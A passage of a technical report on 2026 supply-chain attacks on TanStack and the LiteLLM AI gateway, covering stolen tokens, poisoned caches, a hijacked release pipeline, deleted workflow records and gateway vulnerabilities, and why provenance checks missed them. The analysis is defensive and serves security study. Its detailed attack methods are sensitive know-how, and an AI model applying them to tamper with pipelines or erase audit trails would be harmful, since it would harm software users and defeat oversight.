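Most users get little direct protection from provenance because their installers don't check it. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, pip, Python's standard installer, and its rival uv don't verify attestations when installing packages. Trail of Bits has been working on a way to add this to pip. In the meantime, a project can record each package's expected signer in a lockfile, which lists the exact versions the project uses, and reviewers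 can look for changes there. For npm packages, users can run `npm audit signatures` separately or turn on pnpm's rule.

PyPI's checks don't fill this gap, because PyPI verifies an attestation if a file has one but still accepts files without one, as it did with Ultralytics 8.3.45.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance in 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development libraries. Every version had valid provenance that identified the correct repository and workflow. Within 48 hours, the campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, had spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI, with 403 malicious versions in total, according to a count by the security company Mend, reported by VentureBeat. Nesbitt's list of compromised packages includes two Python packages for AI applications, mistralai (the SDK for Mistral's models) and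 guardrails-ai (a library of guardrails).

The attack on TanStack began much like the one on Ultralytics. Code from an outsider's proposed change poisoned a cache that the release workflow then used. This time the planted code copied the workflow's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Trusted publishing had removed the stored password, but code running inside the workflow could still use the workflow's identity.

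Several reports described the provenance as "Level 3", which SLSA (2026) disputes. SLSA is a framework that grades how far users can rely on a build:

- Level 1 requires provenance to exist.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service and provenance that users can authenticate. An outsider can't forge it for a repository that the outsider doesn't control.
- Level 3 also requires isolation. One build must not be able to poison another's cache, reach the service's signing secrets or influence later builds.

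npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the poisoned cache, and the same reasoning applies to Ultralytics. But Level 3 doesn't show that the source is harmless. On GitHub, projects reach it by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

A strict installer would have accepted the TanStack packages, but the pipeline's own records contained a warning sign. Both release runs failed after a test step caught a problem, yet new packages had appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for this combination would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of it from outside researchers (InfoQ, 2026).

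Such cases are no longer rare. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had sent through the projects' own trusted publishers. Attackers can also delete pipeline records. The one who compromised the npm package intercom-client in April 2026 deleted the record of the workflow run. Sigstore's public log is harder to erase, but its entries don't show what happened inside a build.

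Maintainers can look for these weaknesses before an attacker does. Nesbitt scanned the workflows of Python projects with zizmor, a free tool that Woodruff wrote, and found 1,348 repositories that combined the two weaknesses behind the TanStack attack. This is an upper limit, because zizmor can't detect every protective setting. In one case, zizmor flagged the line that an attacker exploited three weeks later. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release, which stops an attacker who can start the release workflow but not one whose code is already running inside it.

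## The March 2026 LiteLLM compromise: a stolen publishing credential

In March 2026 attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The Ultralytics attacker had published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 in much the same way, but LiteLLM is an AI gateway. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* treats a central LiteLLM server as a more valuable target than the SDK alone, because the server holds the keys for every model provider the organisation uses.

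LiteLLM is also widely used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 15 to 20 million installs a week, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 24 million a week. According to Trend Micro, the security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it analysed. Many of these users never chose LiteLLM but got it as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it.

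### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. A scanner like this needs to read almost everything in the environment where it runs, including any passwords.

In late February an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to hostile code. Trend Micro, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the add-on still ran the real scan after the hostile code and produced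 normal output, so its users had no reason to suspect anything.

LiteLLM's release pipeline used Trivy to check LiteLLM's own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three mistakes that together exposed the PyPI token:

1. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read what only the publishing step needed.
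2. The publishing credentials were long-lived and sat in that environment as ordinary settings.
3. The pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one.

On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its repository, so comparing the packages with the public source would have exposed both versions. Checking for missing provenance would have been less useful, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing and so its earlier releases had no provenance either.

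### What the malware took, and how it came to light

Both versions searched the machine for credentials and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the targets included cloud and database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and the settings where applications usually keep their model providers' keys. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, so it mainly threatened gateway servers. But the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

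A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack by making the malware launch copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, while he was testing a code editor plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. He traced the crash to the package, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the company's reports to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers. Trend Micro thinks that without the bug the theft could have gone on for days or weeks.

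The attackers then tried to bury the warning. Snyk counted 88 comments that 73 hijacked accounts posted within 102 seconds on the GitHub page where users were discussing the problem. Somebody also used a LiteLLM maintainer's compromised account to close the discussion, so users had to open another.

Tools that look for packages already known to be malicious could not have helped the first victims. The official Python advisory came out at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. Schaumann (2026) sent the advisory to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

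### How long the malicious versions were available

Published accounts of the exposure range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Duration | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Upload to quarantine, by the company's account |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | Upload to a quarantine at 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload to quarantine |
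| Snyk | About 3 hours | Upload to a quarantine at about 13:38 |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 5 hours 21 minutes | The period in which an installation might be affected, up to 16:00 |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine, which stops people from installing a package while administrators investigate. The shorter figures also conflict with the timing of the first reports. Snyk dates the first public report to 11:48, and PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come before both reports.

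The five-hour window is a cautious choice for users checking their own systems, since it ends at 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. Using the 40-minute figure would be risky, because a company that looked only at installations before 11:25 would miss about an hour and three-quarters in which PyPI was still supplying the malware.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full window. Neither figure equals the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times.

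### The estimate of 2,500 organisations

Stolen files from the campaign surfaced in August 2026. The security company Hudson Rock (2026) obtained an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 collections of data from build machines to 2,488 company domains. Another company, CloudSEK, published a dataset of more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines. CloudSEK's pipeline count is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that it may not represent separate pipelines.

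CloudSEK calls these figures reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Headlines presented them as a count of victims. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers did take the files, but CloudSEK had to infer whose they were from clues such as machine names and developers' email domains. It rates each match as high or medium confidence. The 2,500 figure is therefore an estimate of how many organisations may have been exposed, and an organisation's presence on the list doesn't confirm that anything was stolen from it.

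Most of this data probably did not come through LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed during a five-day collection run before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. That run would have started around 19 March, the day of the Trivy attack. If SOCRadar is right, only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations were first exposed after LiteLLM 1.82.7 came out.

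The estimate could also be too low. GitGuardian (2026), which specialises in finding leaked credentials, reports that many of the stolen collections contain no email address, domain or machine name. Without these, nobody can warn those victims, who may still be using the stolen passwords.

### Prompts, responses and logs

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes malware that collected, encrypted and sent out credentials, installed a backdoor, checked for further instructions, and could try to spread to other machines in the same cluster. Trend Micro confirmed the code for stealing credentials and sending them out, but found no confirmed case of the malware spreading through a cluster. When Trend Micro published its analysis, there was no public report of anyone using the stolen credentials. None of the analyses by LiteLLM, PyPI, Snyk, Trend Micro or Datadog reports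 that the malware altered prompts, responses or logs.

On a gateway server, hostile code inside LiteLLM could also have read every prompt, rewritten tool calls or switched off guardrails. The backdoor could download and run any program the attackers chose. When Trend Micro examined it, the attackers' server was returning a harmless link that left the backdoor idle. That is reassuring, but the attackers could have tampered with a particular server later, so the owner of an infected gateway would have to examine that server.

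Trend Micro also says a thief could use stolen model keys to run up bills, read past conversations at some providers, and inject responses into a company's AI products. Injecting responses probably requires more than a key, because a key doesn't place the thief between the provider and the company's users.

Even with every log intact, the gateway's usual oversight tools would have been little help, because they record requests to models and the theft didn't involve any. A record of the server's outgoing connections would have given an overseer a better chance of detecting the theft, because the malware sent the stolen data to an address that imitated LiteLLM's but didn't belong to the company. Trend Micro argues that restricting the gateway to a list of approved addresses would have blocked the transfer.

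### Fixing the version

The simplest defence for someone installing a package is pinning, which means requiring one exact version. At 11:00 on 24 March, a project that required LiteLLM 1.80 or later would have installed 1.82.8, the newest version, while a project pinned to 1.82.6 would have been safe.

FutureSearch found that 88% of packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the latest release. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious versions were installed nearly 800 times a minute on average while they were available.

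A lockfile can also record each package's hash, so that the installer refuses a file whose contents have changed under the same version number. PyPI recommends this, but it protects only projects that recorded a clean version first. Snyk points out that the malicious files would have passed a hash check because they were the files PyPI had published. A developer who created a lockfile at noon that day could have recorded the malware's hash, and the check would then have accepted the malware on every later installation.

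A library's lockfile also doesn't apply when other people install the library. Its author may build it with a safe, locked version of LiteLLM, but everyone who installs it gets the newest version that its published requirements allow. McMahon had a similar problem with the plugin.

Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a fixed list of dependencies and did not install the compromised PyPI packages in it. But these users were also lucky. Dholakia and Jaff say the credentials for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI token, so the malicious scanner could have taken those too. TeamPCP had pushed malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, a public site for container images, only two days earlier.

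### Waiting a day

Pinned versions eventually need updating, and a project that updates while a compromised release is available is as exposed as one that never pinned. Waiting before installing new releases reduces this risk. A one-day wait would have kept out all four compromised Ultralytics versions.

With a one-day delay, LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have become available to the installer at 10:39 on 25 March. PyPI had quarantined it by about 13:11 on 24 March, almost 21 and a half hours earlier. Even if the malware had stayed up until 16:00, it would have been removed more than 18 hours before the installer could select it. Throughout the attack, the installer would have skipped both malicious versions and chosen the newest one that was at least a day old.

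A three-hour delay would also have worked, but only just. It would have failed three days later, when TeamPCP compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, because PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine that package. PyPI's own example uses a three-day delay. PyPI noted in its report of 2 April that the installer uv already supported such a rule and that pip would support it later that month.

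A delay also holds up security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a scan for known vulnerabilities so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, already make this exception by default. The exception should require an independent advisory, because an attacker with a stolen token can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

Delaying upgrades may also be getting more dangerous. In a post from autumn 2026, LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs before users have upgraded. The company plans to distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately before making them public. This gives customers a head start, but fewer outsiders can inspect a release that customers are under pressure to install quickly.

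A harder objection is that somebody has to look at a new release first. Trend Micro advises companies to "let someone else's infrastructure test the newest release", which can't work if everyone does it. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware by installing a version that was less than an hour old. With a one-day delay, McMahon's machine would not have crashed, and the malware might still have been in the release when everyone installed it the next morning.

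Still, people can examine a package without using it in their work. Security researchers regularly scan new releases on PyPI, and reports from its most trusted contributors can trigger a quarantine automatically, as happened with telnyx. Delaying installation gives them time to do this. A delay makes most sense for gateway servers and release pipelines, which hold the most valuable credentials, provided that researchers and isolated test machines still open new releases immediately.

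### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week and replaced its credentials. It compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the public source and found that they matched. The security companies Mandiant and Veria Labs helped investigate. Version 1.83.0 was the first release from a rebuilt pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*.

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a new pipeline that runs security scans and tests in isolated environments and handles publishing in a separate repository. This separation is the most direct answer to the March attack, because a compromised scanner should no longer be able to reach the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to pin the pipeline's tools and wait before upgrading them.

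LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing as well. FutureSearch claims that this would have prevented the attack, but two months later the TanStack attackers got around trusted publishing with hostile code inside the release workflow. Separating scanning from publishing therefore matters at least as much.

LiteLLM began signing its container images so that users could reject an image that someone had uploaded with a stolen password. It signed every release with the same stored key, and it had planned but not yet added build provenance under the SLSA framework. These signatures could not protect users from the malicious release in October, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it.

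## The October 2026 LiteLLM compromise: a malicious release signed by the official pipeline

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 of the gateway, a malicious release that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. In March, attackers had bypassed the pipeline by uploading their versions directly to PyPI with a stolen token. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline so that it held no such token, but in October an attacker took control of it. GitGuardian knows of no source that links the two attacks.

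*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, is the fullest account. Their company's mistakes made the attack possible, but they are frank about those mistakes, and outside researchers have confirmed parts of their account.

### A key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service for running coding agents. According to GitGuardian, the team noticed and deleted the file about three hours later. Jensen and Wang say the team also recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

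Anyone who had copied the file before it was deleted could still use the key in it. The key kept working for four and a half months, and on 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform, where they found a GitHub access token.

The platform's agents used this token to propose code changes. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was not restricted to that task, so the attacker gained an owner's control over every repository. LiteLLM could have given the agents a token that only allowed them to propose changes.

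Two-factor authentication didn't help. GitHub usually asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that it doesn't ask anyone using this kind of token, which comes from a login that has already passed the check.

Late that evening the attacker ran workflows in two of the company's repositories to steal the tokens of two more engineers, both with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys to AI models.

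### The morning of 21 October

The release came 11 days later, at 4:39 a.m. California time. The table combines times from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang with the time of the first public alert by the security company Socket.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and points the pipeline at a lookalike source repository |
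| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The matching container images appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's run records |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes its alert |
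| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious images or replacing them with clean ones |

The lookalike repository was called Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.

An outsider found the problem 27 minutes after publication, but the package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes in total. About half of that time passed between Machluf's report and LiteLLM learning of the release. Once the company knew, the quarantine took less than half an hour. A quicker way for researchers to reach someone on duty would therefore have saved more time than faster removal.

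The container images stayed up longer, for 2 hours 34 minutes. Jensen and Wang say the company had to wake the people who could access its Docker Hub account.

### What each safeguard did

The owner's token could override several of LiteLLM's security controls at once. The controls were therefore not very independent, although LiteLLM wrote on the evening of the attack that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

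LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing after March, as PyPI confirms, so the pipeline held no PyPI password to steal. But the attacker left the registered workflow in place and changed where it fetched LiteLLM's source code. PyPI accepted the upload because it came from the expected pipeline.

The company had also moved publishing into a separate repository. This was a good response to the March attack, but it did little against someone with an owner's control of both repositories.

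Image signing failed for much the same reason as trusted publishing. Dholakia had said its purpose was to let users verify that LiteLLM's images "came from us", but LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious images.

LiteLLM had also made its release tags on Docker Hub immutable, so that nobody could swap the image behind an existing version number, but the attacker used a new version number. Other tags, such as "latest", are supposed to move to each new release, and they moved to the malicious one. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, lists three such tags and warns anyone who ran them that morning to treat their machines as affected.

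The repository's protections were the only safeguard that delayed the attacker. According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker first tried to get the pipeline change through normal review, where it might have passed for routine work, but couldn't get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change directly.

Jensen and Wang call this the "noisier" approach because such actions leave conspicuous entries in GitHub's audit log. Those entries existed at least half an hour before the package reached PyPI. An alert to someone on call could have stopped the release, as could a rule that blocks publishing for a few hours after anyone weakens the release repository's protections. But LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the package had been public for more than an hour.

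The last safeguard was approval by two people. Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account approves it from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release more often and to add bug fixes to older versions. Any engineer could now start a release, and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker held several engineers' tokens, and used one to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

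Jensen and Wang note that relaxing the rule may have made no difference, because an attacker with an owner's token could have loosened or removed the original rule. But the original rule would still have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change or give up, and Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid drawing attention in the audit log. The office device would have been a much stronger barrier if the rule had been enforced outside GitHub, where the owner's token had no power.

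### What a provenance check would have concluded

It is less certain what build provenance came with the files on PyPI. LiteLLM was still planning SLSA provenance in spring. The files are more likely to have included PyPI's simpler attestations, because PyPI's official upload tool produces them by default.

An attestation for 1.107.0 would have listed LiteLLM's genuine release repository and release workflow, because the signing certificate identifies the repository where the workflow ran. It would not have listed the lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, which only supplied code that the workflow downloaded. A strict verifier that checked for the right repository and workflow would therefore have accepted the package, as it would have accepted the TanStack packages in May.

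If the files had no attestation, a strict verifier would have refused them. But it would presumably also have refused the genuine releases before 1.107.0, since the same pipeline published them and they would have had no attestation either. In both cases, the verifier could not have told the malicious release from a good one.

LiteLLM's separate release repository makes this kind of provenance less informative. When a project publishes from the repository that holds its code, the attestation identifies the version of the code. LiteLLM's attestation would instead identify a version of the release instructions. An investigator could still open that version and find the lookalike's name in it, but an installer that checks only the repository and workflow would miss it.

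Fuller provenance could list every source a build used. A verifier could then refuse any LiteLLM package whose code didn't come from BerriAI/litellm. That check would have stopped 1.107.0, because the name of its malicious source had an extra hyphen. This works only if the attacker can't also change whatever writes the list, which is why SLSA's Level 3 requires isolation.

### What exposed the mismatch

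In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026), of the security company SafeDep, describes working out where the malicious code had entered by hashing every file in the published source archive and looking for the same hashes in the public repository. The archive matched a version of LiteLLM's code from 08:50 that morning, except for five files.

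Four of the five files had a harmless extra line about a readme file, and the same line appears in the genuine version 1.106.2. The fifth file, which held the project's packaging settings, had an additional line that appeared in no public commit and made the build put the attacker's files into the finished packages.

The release's GitHub tag was also wrong. It pointed to code from about two hours earlier, with settings that gave the version number as 1.108.0. The March versions had no matching release on GitHub, but in October anyone who checked only for a tag would have found one.

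The source archive contained the suspicious line but not the malware, which was only in the ready-to-install packages for Linux, macOS and Windows. This makes the compromise easier to detect than the one in xz, where the release archive itself contained the hostile code. Rebuilding the LiteLLM packages from the archive would have produced packages without the attacker's files, and comparing the archive with the repository would also have revealed a difference.

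Singh's analysis, dated 21 October, came too late to stop anyone from installing the package, because PyPI had already removed the release. Machluf and others had warned about it before Singh's comparison explained how the attack worked.

### Whether an installer could have refused it

A computer could run Singh's comparison within minutes of an upload, but it is hard to decide which differences to allow. An installer that required every file to match the public source exactly would have rejected 1.107.0, but also the genuine 1.106.2 because of the readme lines. Users would soon have turned that check off. A more practical check would have allowed those known edits and rejected anything else that wasn't in the public repository. Somebody other than LiteLLM would have to run it, since the attacker controlled LiteLLM's pipeline.

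| Check before installation | Result for 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| The hash matches the one on PyPI | Accept |
| The container image has LiteLLM's valid signature | Accept |
| Any attestation comes from LiteLLM's release workflow | Accept |
| GitHub has a tag for this version | Accept |
| The files match the public source, apart from known harmless edits | Refuse |
| The version is at least a day old | Refuse |
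| The project's lockfile requires an earlier version | Refuse |

The last two checks were already available to ordinary users. With a one-day delay, an installer could not have selected 1.107.0 until 11:39 on 22 October, more than 22 hours after the quarantine. A two-hour delay would also have been long enough, with 16 minutes to spare. But a delay in Python's installer doesn't apply to container images. Someone who started the image tagged "latest" that morning got the malicious version, unless they had pinned the image by its hash.

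Tools that rely on public warnings would mostly have acted too late. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared 18 minutes after PyPI quarantined the package. The warning could still have helped some container users, because LiteLLM took another 39 minutes to finish dealing with the images.

### Downloads and stolen keys

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, and that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. As in March, a download count doesn't establish the number of victims, and nobody has published a count of infected machines.

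Wiz's figure works out at about 470 downloads a minute, compared with nearly 800 for the malicious versions in March by PyPI's count. More projects may have pinned LiteLLM or delayed installing new releases after the first attack. But the comparison is rough, because the counts come from different organisations and the attacks happened at different times of day.

According to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), the malware ran whenever Python started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had in March, and it could load further code from elsewhere. It collected the usual passwords and cloud credentials. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), it also took model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

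Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had quarantined the package almost three hours earlier, which prevented new infections but didn't protect credentials that had already leaked. Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the malicious release.

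A thief with stolen keys and logins can bypass the gateway, so the gateway's records would look normal while the thief ran up charges. The organisation would have to notice the extra use in the provider's records or on the bill.

There has been no public report that the attacker altered prompts, responses or gateway logs. The attacker's known behaviour suggests they wanted free access to models, both inside LiteLLM's systems and on victims' accounts, and tampering with prompts would not have helped them get it. But the backdoor could have run any code, as in March, including code that altered logs, so the owner of an infected gateway can't rule out tampering by reading its logs.

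GitGuardian warns that some of the malicious files could remain after the package is uninstalled. It advises victims to rebuild the affected system from trusted files and then replace their credentials from a clean machine. If they replace the credentials first, the attacker could steal the new ones too.

### The deleted pipeline records

The attacker tried twice to remove evidence. On 10 October, they tried to delete the records of the two workflow runs that had stolen the engineers' tokens. They tried again on 21 October, about 15 minutes after the malicious package was uploaded, this time with the records of the production and staging runs behind the release. Investigators would normally start with these records because they usually contain a detailed log of what a pipeline did.

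Other evidence survived, including the malicious packages, which Singh could compare with a public repository with an intact history. Socket found separate evidence of the October 10 workflows, and Zanki (2026) published it in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* the same evening as LiteLLM's root-cause report. Jensen and Wang also reviewed what the attacker did in the company's other internal systems.

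LiteLLM could date the second set of deletions to within a minute, so some record of them must have been out of the attacker's reach. That record was probably GitHub's audit log, which is separate from the logs of individual pipeline runs and which the attacker seems to have worried about.

Such a trace could also have served as a warning, because maintainers rarely have a reason to delete the record of a workflow minutes after it runs. If LiteLLM had received and investigated an alert about the deletions on 10 October, it would have had 11 days to revoke the stolen tokens before the release.

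The investigators were initially wrong about where the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token. At 20:30 on 21 October, LiteLLM announced that it believed it had identified the chain of events. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the company then thought the attacker had found the token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. This was plausible because LiteLLM had reported a fault in March that could write users' keys into a gateway's logs. On 23 October, Jensen and Wang traced the token to the Agent Platform instead. LiteLLM left the earlier statements online with a note that parts of them were wrong or incomplete.

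### LiteLLM's response

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation, leaving only one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It then assumed that all its credentials had leaked and began revoking every token for every internal system and outside vendor. This was a sensible precaution after the failure to revoke one key in May, and it let the company act without knowing exactly what the attacker had taken.

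The company replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored key and moved to "keyless" signing, which uses short-lived certificates like those behind PyPI's attestations, so a thief can no longer copy the key and sign images elsewhere. But the change would not have stopped 1.107.0, because the hijacked pipeline could have requested a certificate like any other run.

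The attack affected only the public registries, so enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private release weren't affected. On 12 November the company opened the private registry it had planned for urgent security fixes. The registry may also protect customers from a malicious public release, but only if an attacker who takes over the public pipeline can't also publish to the private registry.

On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with longer support. These changes could reduce the pressure that led it to relax the approval rule in October, and customers who stay on one version longer would install fewer new releases. On 23 November, LiteLLM reported that Trail of Bits had helped strengthen the gateway and that more fixes were coming.

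## Genuine gateways taken over through their own flaws in 2026

Even if a gateway's software is authentic, correctly signed and free of hostile code, an intruder can take control of it through a vulnerability, a mistake in the gateway's own code that lets someone do things they shouldn't be able to do. Hashes, signatures and build provenance don't help, because the installed files are the ones the developers meant to publish. Reinstalling the same version doesn't help either, because it contains the same mistake.

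Researchers found many such flaws in LiteLLM in 2026, partly because more people were looking. After the first malicious release in March, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outsiders who reported flaws. In May, contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking contest also broke into LiteLLM, according to Trend Micro.

### LiteLLM's flaws from April to June

Each flaw below has a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, but they come from different versions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little.

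| Flaw | Date in 2026 | Severity | What an attacker could gain | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | 3 April | Critical | Another user's identity, if an optional login method was on | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | By 7 April | High | Control of the gateway's configuration, starting from a valid key | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | 10 April | 8.8 | Control of the server, through a guardrail feature | By 1.83.14 |
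| CVE-2026-42208 | 20 April | 9.3 | The contents of the gateway's database, without a login | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | June (CISA's listing) | 8.7 | Control of the server, starting from a valid key | 1.83.7 |
| Three flaws combined, including CVE-2026-40217 | June | 9.9 | Administrator rights and control of the server, starting from an ordinary account | 1.83.14 |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) notes that the login method involved in the first flaw is off by default and that most installations were safe. The second flaw, which Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026040799* (2026) attributes to weak access control, matters more for oversight because it affected the gateway's configuration.

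Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes the combination of flaws in the last row. One of these flaws let users promote themselves to administrator, and Red Hat's *Bug 2480634 (CVE-2026-47102)* (2026) recorded it on 21 May. The Hacker News (2026) dates the full set of fixes to 2 May, so users who kept up to date were protected about a month before Obsidian published the details.

Some upgrades fixed more than one flaw. Anyone who installed version 1.83.7 because of the database flaw in April was already safe from the flaw CISA listed in June. But they needed 1.83.14 for Obsidian's combination, and 1.84.0 for another flaw CISA listed in September.

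### How quickly the attacks came

The April database flaw was in the code that checks users' keys. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker without a key could read the gateway's database and possibly change it. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after it appeared in GitHub's global advisory database, which feeds many automatic warning tools.

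The attempt was unusually precise, targeting the parts of the database that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and server settings while ignoring the lists of users and teams. Clark infers that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public code or had help from an AI model. Sysdig saw nobody use stolen keys afterwards, so a theft remains unconfirmed.

Some defenders had longer than 36 hours to act. LiteLLM had published the advisory in its own repository on 20 April, more than five days before the attempt, and had released the fix before that. A company that waited one day before installing new releases, as a precaution against malicious ones, would still have had the fix at least four days before the attempt. A company that relied on automatic warnings would have learned of the flaw late on Friday afternoon, and the attempt came early on Sunday morning (UTC).

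CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix them. It added the database flaw on 8 May, 12 days after Sysdig's first sighting, and set a deadline of 11 May. An organisation that waited for the listing would have acted far too late. In June, CISA added CVE-2026-42271, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. That flaw could let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's server (The Hacker News, 2026).

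Attackers often study a fix as soon as it appears in public code, before the flaw has a CVE number, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Wiz's evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, also based on honeypots, reports attempts to exploit LiteLLM's guardrail flaw within days of its disclosure on 10 April. The full set of fixes for Obsidian's combination, which includes that flaw, came out three weeks after the disclosure.

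### A real gateway under an intruder's control

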